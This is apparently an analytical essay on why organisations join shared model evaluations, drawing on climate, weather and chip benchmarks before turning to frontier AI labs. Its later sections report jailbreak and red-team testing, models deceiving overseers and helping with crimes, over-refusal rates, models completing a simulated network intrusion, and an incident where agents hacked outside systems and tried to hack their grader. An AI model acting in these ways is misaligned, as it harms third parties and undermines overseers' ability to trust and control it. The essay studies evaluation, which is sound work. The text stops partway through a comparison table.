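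The Department of Energy's position was unclear. In January 2025 its modelling team was still preparing its views on what CMIP7 should request, and E3SM's *CMIP7 Data Request* records that the team had answered an initial survey. Fourteen months later a spokesperson for the Livermore laboratory couldn't answer Harvey's questions about CMIP because several staff were out of the office. Paul Durack, who had worked on CMIP there for years, had moved to a government department in Western Australia.

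NCAR was in the most trouble. Live Science's *Forced closure of premier US weather-modeling institute could endanger millions of Americans* reports that the administration announced on 16 December 2025 that it would dismantle the centre. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called it "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country". The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds NCAR, then took a series of steps:

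- On 23 January it asked for ideas on how to move NCAR's main functions to other institutions, and even on private uses for its laboratory above Boulder, according to CPR News' *As the Trump administration targets NCAR, scientists rally to defend the ‘mothership’* (2026).
- In February it announced that an unnamed third party would take over NCAR's supercomputing centre in Wyoming, which about 1,500 researchers use. Freedman (2026), in *Trump admin is pulling supercomputers out of key weather and climate research*, notes that the January request supported the centre's weather programmes but didn't mention climate research among the work that would continue.

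In March NCAR told Harvey that it was operating normally while it awaited instructions from the NSF. The consortium of universities that manages it went to court the same month, according to UP Magazine's *Trump contre la science du climat*. By early June a judge had ruled that the administration could not dismantle the centre, though Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*, warned that the damage might already have been done. On 20 August the Environmental Defense Fund filed another suit, claiming that the administration lacks the authority to shut the centre down, according to Clark (2026) in *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*.

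*What Americans Lose If Their National Center for Atmospheric Research Is Dismantled*, an opinion piece in Eos, points out that Congress rejected the proposed cuts to the NSF, although its spending bill contained nothing to protect NCAR as a single institution. NOAA's laboratory could appeal to Congress's wishes against the White House's. NCAR's budget largely survived, but losing the executive branch's support for climate work was enough to leave the centre unsure what it would be allowed to do.

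CMIP offered American centres the same benefits in 2026 as in 2024, including outside scrutiny, standing and a place in IPCC figures. Their participation nevertheless became doubtful, which suggests that these benefits can't keep a centre in CMIP against its government's wishes. It doesn't show that the centres joined because the government wanted them to. Dunne and his colleagues evidently still wanted to take part, and no American group had announced by March that it was pulling out. The evidence is also hard to interpret because the administration was cutting climate science as a whole, and a group that loses its building and programmers will contribute less to everything, whatever its funder thinks of CMIP.

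### Investors

A funder has most influence when it provides a large part of an organisation's money and wants the results to be public. The British government meets both conditions for the Hadley Centre. Nobody quite meets both for a frontier lab, although several groups meet one.

In financial terms, investors are the closest equivalent to the funders of climate modelling centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised tens of billions of dollars because building their models costs more than the companies earn, and an investor who is about to provide several billion can ask to see almost anything. But that investor gains little from publication, because it can read unflattering test results privately, under a confidentiality agreement, before it decides on a price, and bad publicity costs it money once it owns a share.

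Investors at the established companies have less influence. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders hold a majority at its parent company, Alphabet, so outside shareholders can't force either company to join a test scheme.

The best precedent for investor pressure is CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which has sent big companies a common questionnaire on their emissions since the early 2000s on behalf of large investors. Many companies ignored it at first, but thousands now answer, though most countries don't require them to. Fund managers who hold shares in hundreds of companies want to compare them, and they lose little if one looks bad.

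Some AI investors have similarly broad holdings. Index funds own Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon together, and Nvidia has invested in several competing labs. These investors might well want a common set of results. But CDP collects what companies report about themselves, and for years companies calculated their emissions in different ways. Getting companies to answer the same questions, as CDP did, is easier than getting them to take the same test.

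### Customers

Business customers, by contrast, want to compare models before they buy, but few are big enough for a lab to change its practices for them. They have more influence when they all ask for the same thing. Software companies that store other firms' data now routinely pay for a SOC 2 audit, in which an accountant checks their security controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. American law doesn't generally require the audit, but corporate buyers stopped signing contracts without one.

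SOC 2 shows how this kind of pressure can produce a weak result. Each company designs its own controls, and the auditor checks whether they meet the criteria and work as described. The company normally shares the report only with customers who promise to keep it confidential. Two companies with very different security can both have clean reports, so a buyer who has both will struggle to tell which company is safer.

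Visa, Mastercard and other card networks did better by agreeing on a single security standard, PCI DSS, for businesses that handle card payments. They could insist on it because few shops can do without cards. The nearest equivalent for AI is the handful of cloud companies that resell several labs' models. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all required a common set of results before they listed a model, any lab that wanted business customers would find it hard to refuse.

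Microsoft has taken a step in this direction. In June 2025 it said it would add a safety ranking, based on public benchmarks, to the model leaderboard on its cloud platform. The ranking lets buyers compare several developers on the same tests, and Microsoft didn't need the developers' agreement to run it. But Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each would be judging models from a developer in which it has a stake. If the three rivals jointly set conditions for selling models, they could also face problems under competition law.

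### Government buyers

Governments are also customers, and they can put almost any condition in a contract. American agencies already require cloud services to pass a common security review, FedRAMP, before buying them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require that the language models they buy follow its principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Requiring a lab to publish its results on a named set of tests would be no more unusual.

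The British government pays for the Hadley Centre's climate programme, whereas an AI lab could afford to give up a government contract. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is at most 1% of one year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

Labs seem to value government business for more than the revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, presumably because officials who get used to a model will keep paying for it, and because government approval reassures other customers. This gives the government more influence than its spending alone would. But a defence ministry that pays for tests of a model's cyber abilities will usually want to keep the results secret, so it is unlikely to demand publication.

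### Insurers

Insurers have the clearest commercial reason to want comparable results, because they need to know which of two customers is riskier. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys ordinary cars, crashes them in the same way and publishes a rating for each. Manufacturers never agreed to take part and have no say in which results are published. They have still redesigned cars to earn better ratings, because buyers read them.

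An insurers' institute could do the same with released AI models, but insurers would first have to want to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Insurers have little data on past losses from which to calculate prices, and they fear that a fault in one popular model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. A few specialist firms sell cover for AI products, but mostly to companies that use the models rather than the labs that build them.

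A lab can also do without insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle possible legal claims. A nuclear power station can't go without insurance. American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer makes membership a condition of cover. This requirement is a strong incentive to join, but insurers only need to see the results themselves, and the institute keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential.

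### What the laws require

Lawmakers can influence a lab without funding it. Several legislatures have passed rules for frontier models since 2024, and most of these rules require some kind of testing or disclosure.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, with special obligations for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses such a risk. Since August 2025, developers of new models in this category have had to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also try to make the models misbehave, document the attempts, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

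The Act mentions standardised protocols but doesn't supply them, so it doesn't set a shared test. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to explain how developers could comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and normally bring in independent outside evaluators. They choose the tests themselves. They have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as necessary to reduce the risks.

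Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not among the first signatories either. Non-signatories must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act, so the refusals mainly reflect how companies feel about extra commitments.

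California and New York have written lighter rules, and neither state's law names a specific test. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. The report must describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but developers don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

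Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. California's legislators considered outside audits for SB 53 but dropped them before it passed, so this is an advance in checking what labs say. Whether the audits would help people compare labs depends on the standard auditors use. If they check each lab against its own framework, a lab that keeps modest promises will pass as easily as one that keeps ambitious ones.

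California's SB 813, which did not become law in 2025, is the most interesting bill for a voluntary scheme because it offers a reward. As first proposed, it would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to apply, and those that obtained a certificate would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. This protection is another selective incentive and could be valuable, because a single lawsuit over a serious accident could cost far more than a full round of tests. But the bill would allow several certifying bodies with different standards. Results would be comparable only between labs that picked the same body, and a lab worried about its score could look for the most lenient one.

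The newest agreement, and the one with the least legal force, is the White House accord on advanced AI that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Meta signed it after refusing the European code, possibly because the accord asks for less. An external auditor who reports to a company's board may improve the company's behaviour, but doesn't give the public anything to compare.

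The federal government also opposes the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A lab that expects courts to strike down those laws has less reason to build its testing around them.

### A duty to be tested and a duty to take the same test

Every rule described above would allow labs to comply with tests whose results can't be compared. Suppose a law requires an annual test for dangerous biological knowledge. One lab gives its model 200 multiple-choice questions, while another has biologists try for a week to get a working plan from its model. Both labs hire outside evaluators, conclude that their models are acceptable, and comply with the law. The public learns that both labs have tested their models, which is useful, but can't tell which model is more dangerous.

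Lawmakers have reasons to leave the choice of tests open. Tests go out of date within months, and one written into a statute would be hard to replace. A bad official test would also mislead everyone at once. For now, regulators may learn more by letting labs and evaluators try different methods than by setting a standard too early.

Bank regulators have avoided many of these problems. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and other regulators had the country's 19 largest bank holding companies estimate their losses under the same two economic scenarios. Each bank used its own models, supervisors checked the estimates, and in May the regulators published the results by name. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. The design closely resembles CMIP's, with common inputs, separate models and a public comparison, except that the banks had to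 take part. The government also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, so it was acting as a funder as well as a regulator.

Congress made the tests a permanent requirement in 2010. The law leaves the scenarios to the Federal Reserve, which writes new ones each year, so the banks don't know in advance which recession to prepare for. An AI law could similarly require developers to take whatever tests a public body sets that year, and to let it publish the scores. That body would face pressure from the companies it tests, as bank regulators did. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that several banks had persuaded regulators to reduce their shortfalls before the results came out.

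The European Commission comes closest to having this power. Under the AI Act it can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is inadequate or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It could apparently run the same tests on every model it examines. Publishing the scores would be harder, because the Act also obliges officials to protect trade secrets. Labs can also keep a model out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle both images and text in Europe, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Leaving a market that large is expensive, but a lab that expected an embarrassing result might delay a launch until it had a better model.

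## Companies that joined shared tests of weather models and AI chips

Google and Nvidia have both entered a shared test of climate models and another of AI chips, though no law required them to. A similar project for weather forecasts was open to companies, but by July 2026 only public bodies had contributed. None of these schemes compares language models, but they show what kinds of shared testing some companies accept voluntarily.

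### AIMIP

An AI climate model learns how the atmosphere behaves from records of past weather, instead of calculating it from the laws of physics. It can need as little as a thousandth of the computing that a physics-based model needs, according to Henn (2026) in *Introducing AIMIP*. But a model that has learned only from the past may be wrong about a warmer world. Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024) thought climate scientists were right to be sceptical about this. In *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, they recommended that a trusted independent party regularly compare AI models with physics-based ones.

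Two researchers, one at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute and one at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), proposed the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) in late 2024. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, leads it. The rules of the first phase follow AMIP's closely:

- Each model simulates the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, given the observed sea temperatures and sea ice.
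- Groups may train the AI part only on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, and only on the years 1979 to 2014. The last ten years are the test.
- Carbon dioxide can't be an input. It rises so steadily that a model could use it as a clock and memorise when particular El Niños happened.
- Each group runs the simulation five times. The organisers also request runs with the whole ocean 2°C and 4°C warmer.
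- Groups submit their output in CMIP's format, and the organisers expect them to document their training and release the model's weights.

A typical model's output is about 190 gigabytes, whereas the average CMIP6 group published more than 300 terabytes. Henn explains that the organisers kept the experiment narrow so that many groups could take part. Following the training rule took more work than storing the files, and Nvidia retrained its model, cBottle, to comply.

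Six groups submitted eight models. Google Research entered two versions of NeuralGCM. Nvidia entered cBottle and submitted DLESyM jointly with the University of Washington. The others came from Ai2, the University of Maryland and the ArchesWeather group, which includes researchers at the French institute INRIA.

The AI models were mostly better than a conventional model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory at reproducing the average climate. Henn reports that the best of them halved the error in measures such as air temperature near the ground. This comparison favours the AI models, because the organisers measured error against ERA5, the data the AI models had trained on. The AI models did worse at simulating climate change. Most underestimated the warming trend, and when the organisers made the ocean 2°C or 4°C warmer, three of them implausibly predicted that the land would cool.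 *AIMIP Phase 1* identifies these as Nvidia's cBottle, Maryland's model and Ai2's own. DLESyM and Google's higher-resolution version of NeuralGCM came fairly close to the conventional model.

Nvidia and the organiser therefore each put their name to a paper that reports an embarrassing result for their own model. The organisers' rule on carbon dioxide probably put Ai2's model at a disadvantage, since a similar version that received carbon dioxide as an input had captured the warming. Common conditions make results comparable, but they don't necessarily show each model at its best, which was also OpenAI's complaint about the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3.

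The organisers were lenient in places. They kept DLESyM in the comparison, disclosing that its training data ran to mid-2016 and so included 18 months of the test period. AIMIP also lacked the independent manager that Ullrich and colleagues wanted, because Henn both ran the comparison and trained Ai2's entry. But the output is public, so others can check his work. PCMDI, the Livermore group that used to run AMIP, already applies its own climate measures to AI models on a web page called *AIMIP (PROTOTYPE)*.

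One of the project's stated goals is to enhance the "visibility and credibility" of AI climate models. Google and Nvidia were already well known, but neither had much standing among climate modellers, and running CMIP's oldest experiment in CMIP's own format was a good way to gain it. They also gave up little by taking part. Google had already released NeuralGCM's code and weights with a paper in 2024. Nvidia makes its money from the chips that such models run on, so an open climate model serves it more as advertising than as a product.

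### WP-MIP

The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), which the World Meteorological Organization supports, also began in late 2024. It compares physics-based models, AI models and hybrids of the two. Contributors run 122 ten-day forecasts, one starting every third day of 2024. The organisers chose 2024 because many AI models had trained on data up to 2022, and sometimes later, so a test on those years would have been too easy.

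Each forecast can start from the contributor's own estimate of the day's weather or from ECMWF's, and the archive stores the two kinds separately. Comparing them shows how much of a model's success comes from its starting data. Germany's physics-based model had larger errors than ECMWF's when each started from its own estimate, but the difference disappeared when both started from ECMWF's.

By July 2026 the archive held 42 sets of forecasts and the reference data, 31 terabytes in total, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Contributors may add new forecasts but can't change old ones. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 contributing institutions, all public or intergovernmental, including ECMWF, the Met Office and the weather agencies of China, Japan and Germany. It says submissions from private partners would be "a welcome expansion", but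 doesn't mention whether any company had been approached or had refused. The nearest link to a company is a co-author who works partly for Brightband, an AI weather start-up.

The candidates included Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind, which all published AI forecasting models in 2022 or 2023. They may not have been involved in the discussions, because a committee of the world's weather services set up the project and recruited through its own channels. They also had less need to join, since AI developers could already compare forecasts on WeatherBench, a public leaderboard. A wish to protect their products is a weaker explanation, because forecasts of last year's weather have no commercial value.

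Google's work is in the archive anyway, because the American, Canadian and Japanese agencies each built their AI entries on GraphCast, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2023. Their forecasts had errors similar to those of ECMWF's physics-based model. A company that publishes a good design can't easily stop other groups from entering it in comparisons.

WP-MIP also shows why it is useful to publish forecasts as well as scores. Forecasts are usually scored by their average error, which counts a misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it occurred. A model can therefore improve its score by smoothing storms away. The Chinese AI model had the lowest error beyond the seventh day and would have come first on a leaderboard. But because the project had the forecasts, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues could show that the model had achieved this by suppressing weather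 it couldn't predict.

### MLPerf

MLPerf is a set of speed tests for the chips and computers that run AI. MLCommons, a consortium with more than 130 members, publishes the results. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality, and the inference tests measure how fast it produces answers. In the stricter "Closed" division, every entrant uses the same reference model. Entrants must meet an accuracy threshold, so they can't gain speed by accepting worse answers. They publish their code and review one another's entries before the results come out.

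Sales are clearly at stake. MLCommons (2026) calls the results critical information for customers buying AI systems, and in MLCommons (2025) a co-chair of the training group says hardware companies use the tests to "showcase their products". MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) gives each entrant 300 words to describe its own results, with a note that the views aren't those of MLCommons. AMD used its space to announce its "most comprehensive" training submission to date.

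The companies being tested also help write the tests. Miro Hodak of AMD and an engineer from Dell lead the inference group, and Hodak also co-wrote AMD's account of its own training results. The companies evidently would rather help write the rules and have rivals check the results than have no accepted test.

Most MLPerf entrants make servers or rent out computing. The November 2025 training round had 20 submitters, and MLCommons' *CORRECTION*, a release on the June 2026 round, lists 24. Fourteen names appear on both lists. Lenovo, for example, entered only the earlier round, while Microsoft's Azure, CoreWeave and Google entered only the later one. Amazon, which designs its own AI chips and rents them out, is on neither list. The April 2026 inference round had chips only from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show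 Again*.

Google helped to found MLCommons, but it enters its own chips only in some rounds:

| Round | Results published | Google's part |
|---|---|---|
| Inference v5.0 | April 2025 | Entered its Trillium chip |
| Inference v5.1 | September 2025 | Entered none of its own chips |
| Training v5.1 | November 2025 | Not among the submitters |
| Inference v6.0 | April 2026 | Did not enter Ironwood, the successor to Trillium |
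| Training v6.0 | June 2026 | Among the submitters |
| Training v6.1 | November 2026 | Ten results, four of them on Ironwood |

When Ironwood finally appeared, it was roughly level with Nvidia's GB300. Google reports that 8,192 Ironwood chips trained a version of DeepSeek-V3 to the required quality in 1.70 minutes. Nvidia took 1.38 minutes with 10,240 GB300 chips, according to IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese report on the round. Both runs used about 14,000 chip-minutes. Nvidia's newer chip, Rubin, was about twice as fast as the GB300 when 1,024 of each ran the same test.

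Google may have stayed away until it had a result worth showing, but there are other possible explanations. Preparing an entry takes skilled engineers, and Nvidia's software specialists raised the speed of unchanged hardware by up to 2.7 times in six months on one inference test. Google also already had large customers for its chips, and customers of that size can run their own tests. Anthropic, for example, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of the chips.

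### Choosing which tests to enter

MLPerf has no equivalent of the DECK, so a company can enter one test and skip the rest. Its submission rules have also let companies withdraw their entries for individual tests until shortly before publication, so a company can see how it has done before it commits to publishing anything.

Companies use this freedom. In the June 2026 training round, Nvidia claimed the fastest time on all seven tests. AMD entered three of them (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*). In April, AMD had skipped the DeepSeek-R1 inference test, which the newsletter Key Context considered critically important. When Key Context asked why, AMD said it intended to submit results in the future.

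The gaps make it hard to compare chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) complained that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had used different systems, models and scenarios in the April round, each emphasising its own strengths. In November the German site Hardwareluxx couldn't compare the largest clusters because not every system had run every test. Its article *MLPerf Training v6.1* found only one clean three-way comparison, on a fine-tuning test where each entrant used eight chips.

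The theory of unravelling assumes that buyers treat each missing result as a bad one. Companies do face some pressure of this kind. Key Context put Google's absence in its headline and told the company to take part next time. But Google and AMD both kept selling chips, and AMD needed only to promise that it would submit later.

MLCommons has more control over how companies advertise their results. When CoreWeave announced in November that a new system was 2.7 times as fast as its old one, it added a footnote saying that it had calculated the ratio itself and MLCommons had not verified it. OpenAI's launch table for Astra had no such note telling readers that the three scores came from different harnesses. MLCommons' control isn't complete, though. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Nvidia also publicised preliminary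 figures from a newer test for AI agents before MLCommons had confirmed them.

### What the companies risked

| | AIMIP | WP-MIP | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies taking part | Google, Nvidia | None by July 2026 | Chip makers, server makers, cloud companies |
| Sales at stake | Almost none | Few | Chips, servers and rented computing |
| What entrants disclose | Simulations, training method, model weights | Forecasts | Speed, system details, code |
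| What they can leave out | Some variables | Some variables | Whole tests |
| Who wants whose trust | AI researchers want climate scientists' trust | Weather services want to know which AI models they can trust | Sellers want buyers' trust |

Companies in these schemes disclosed the most where they had the least to sell. Google gave AIMIP the full workings of a climate model but entered its chips in MLPerf only when it chose to. The comparison is useful because it involves one company, but different parts of Google made the decisions. A research team that wants scientists to use its model and a cloud business that wants customers would probably behave differently even under the same rules.

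Three schemes are also too few to support a general rule. Google and Nvidia account for all the corporate entries in AIMIP and much of the interest in MLPerf, so we can observe fewer companies' choices than it appears from the lists. Nobody has published a list of the companies that considered joining but declined, and their reasons would be more informative than those of the companies that joined. The cases do establish that competitors can agree on a test, check one another's work and keep this up for years, as they have in MLPerf, which began in 2018.

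No company in these schemes has had to publish a full set of results on a product it sells. MLPerf covers products on sale but doesn't require full results, while AIMIP comes close to a full set for models that aren't sold. A shared evaluation protocol for frontier labs would need full results on the models they sell. It would also measure things that can alarm the public, so a bad result could lead to demands that a lab withdraw its model, whereas a slow chip only loses sales.

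Chip makers are the closest match to frontier labs because they sell designs that nobody else has. If Lenovo skips a round, buyers can check another server maker's results with the same Nvidia chips. But when Google kept Ironwood out of the April round, buyers who wanted an independent figure had to rent the chips and run the tests themselves.

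## What frontier AI labs have agreed to so far

Frontier labs have let rivals, governments and non-profit groups test their language models, mostly without being legally required to. We can learn more about the labs' incentives from what they allowed and withheld in each case than from their public statements.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They exchanged results to avoid misunderstandings, and both published on 27 August. The tests covered tendencies such as flattering a deluded user, helping with a crime or deceiving the people in charge of the model.

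Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab accessed the other's models through the public API, and each relaxed some of the filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests. Both compared the results with those of their own models.

In Anthropic's largest test, one version of Claude played the user and pressed the model under test to misbehave, and another scored the conversations. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than the best Claude models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with obvious crimes, and a simple request was often enough to get advice on bombs or terrorist attacks.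 The main complaint about o3 was excessive caution. It wrongly refused requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy without web browsing. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. In a jailbreak test, each model received 60 forbidden questions, with each question disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but after reading the answers, OpenAI's staff attributed most of the gap to the automatic grader's mistakes.

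Neither lab claimed that the figures were strictly comparable. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, which almost certainly caused the tool-use errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of conversations. Some of OpenAI's attacks had the opposite bias, because its testers had developed them against OpenAI's own models. Anthropic also had to leave out every test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning, and skipped o3-pro because it didn't work with Anthropic's tools.

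The two labs took a limited risk, because both had released newer models by the time they published, and according to both reports those models did better. OpenAI's weakest results came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it had launched GPT-5 three weeks earlier, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1. Commercial relations between the labs were poor. Wired reported in August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

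OpenAI said the exercise would help to find gaps that either lab might miss alone. Anthropic explained that companies do much of this testing internally and publish it late or never. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought that standard tools, which government institutes could help to provide, would make future rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to stay a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising, and preferred to publish test materials for anyone to use.

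The exchange doesn't seem to have become regular. Anthropic's wider comparisons have been one-sided. For example, a study led by members of its fellowship programme tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between competing principles.

### Government institutes

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. At a summit that month, leading labs backed a plan for governments to test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet allowed it. The institute published its first comparison in May 2024, covering five models on the same tests of chemistry, biology, hacking and jailbreaks. The results differed between models, but the institute identified the models only by colour, so the public could not tell which company had made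 which.

The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their models before and after release. That December, the two institutes published results from a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1, comparing it with several earlier models by name. On 40 public hacking exercises, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best of the earlier models, which included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

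The British institute's simulated attack on a company network is the clearest case of several labs' models taking the same demanding test. The attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which the institute has estimated would take a human expert at least 14 hours. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in three attempts out of ten with a larger budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did so in two out of ten. The simulated company had nobody defending it, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

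Anthropic and OpenAI allowed a government institute to publish, under their names, how well their models could break into a company. But the institute decides which models to test and what to publish, and neither lab has promised that every result will be published. In December 2025 the institute described trends across more than 30 models, mostly without naming them. The most sensitive findings, on biological and chemical weapons, stay largely private because publishing them could help people make such weapons.

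CAISI has also tested models from a lab that didn't volunteer, the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI could download the models because DeepSeek publishes their weights. In September 2025 CAISI compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. CAISI is an American agency, so it is hardly a neutral judge between American and Chinese models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI too.

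Governments can help labs with tests that no private tester can run. A lab can't check whether its model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate, because the correct answers are classified, and Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear weapons agency on such checks. This help goes only to labs that cooperate, so it is a selective incentive in Olson's sense. But it depends on confidential testing and gives a lab no reason to want the results published.

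### Testers who don't need permission

Several organisations test the leading models on the same problems and publish the results for each named model. METR, a non-profit group, times skilled people on software tasks, gives models the same tasks, and estimates how long a task can take a person before a model fails at it half the time. Epoch AI tests models on hard mathematics, and ARC Prize tests them on unfamiliar puzzles and games. None of these organisations needs a lab's agreement to test a model that is on sale.

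Outside researchers normally get the same access as customers, with the safeguards in place. Labs' terms of use can also forbid attempts to get round those safeguards, even for research. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking the companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who do this in good faith.

A tester who wants more access than customers get has to negotiate with the lab, which can then set conditions. OpenAI gave METR confidential information for METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, and in return OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Funding from a lab can cause similar problems. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems. This became widely known only after OpenAI had announced a record score on the test.

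Labs have a practical reason to help these testers, who will publish scores anyway. A lab that cooperates gets some say in the test settings, the subject of OpenAI's dispute with ARC Prize, and can have a score ready for launch day.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes papers on how to test for dangerous capabilities and has helped raise more than $10 million for outside safety research.

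In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and worrying new capabilities. The information is confidential to members, which makes it a club good, like AMIP's early archive. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the forum to exchange information about Chinese labs' attempts at distillation.

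Rivals share this kind of information because withholding it gains them little. If one lab spots a network of fraudulent accounts, it loses nothing by warning another, and it may get a warning in return. Labs have more reason to withhold test scores, because one lab's poor score helps its rivals sell their models. The forum's papers could still be groundwork for a common protocol, but its members have not agreed to publish comparable results through the forum.

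### Evaluators inside the labs

In 2026 two labs agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies. This followed a July accident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors.

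He proposed three steps. Each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would check whether a lab keeps its promises and would report incidents, much as bank supervisors do from offices inside the largest banks.

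Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this endorses the argument without naming a policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, but the White House accord that he and the labs signed at the end of September includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

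Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI are the easiest to compare, since each team has six people.

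| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
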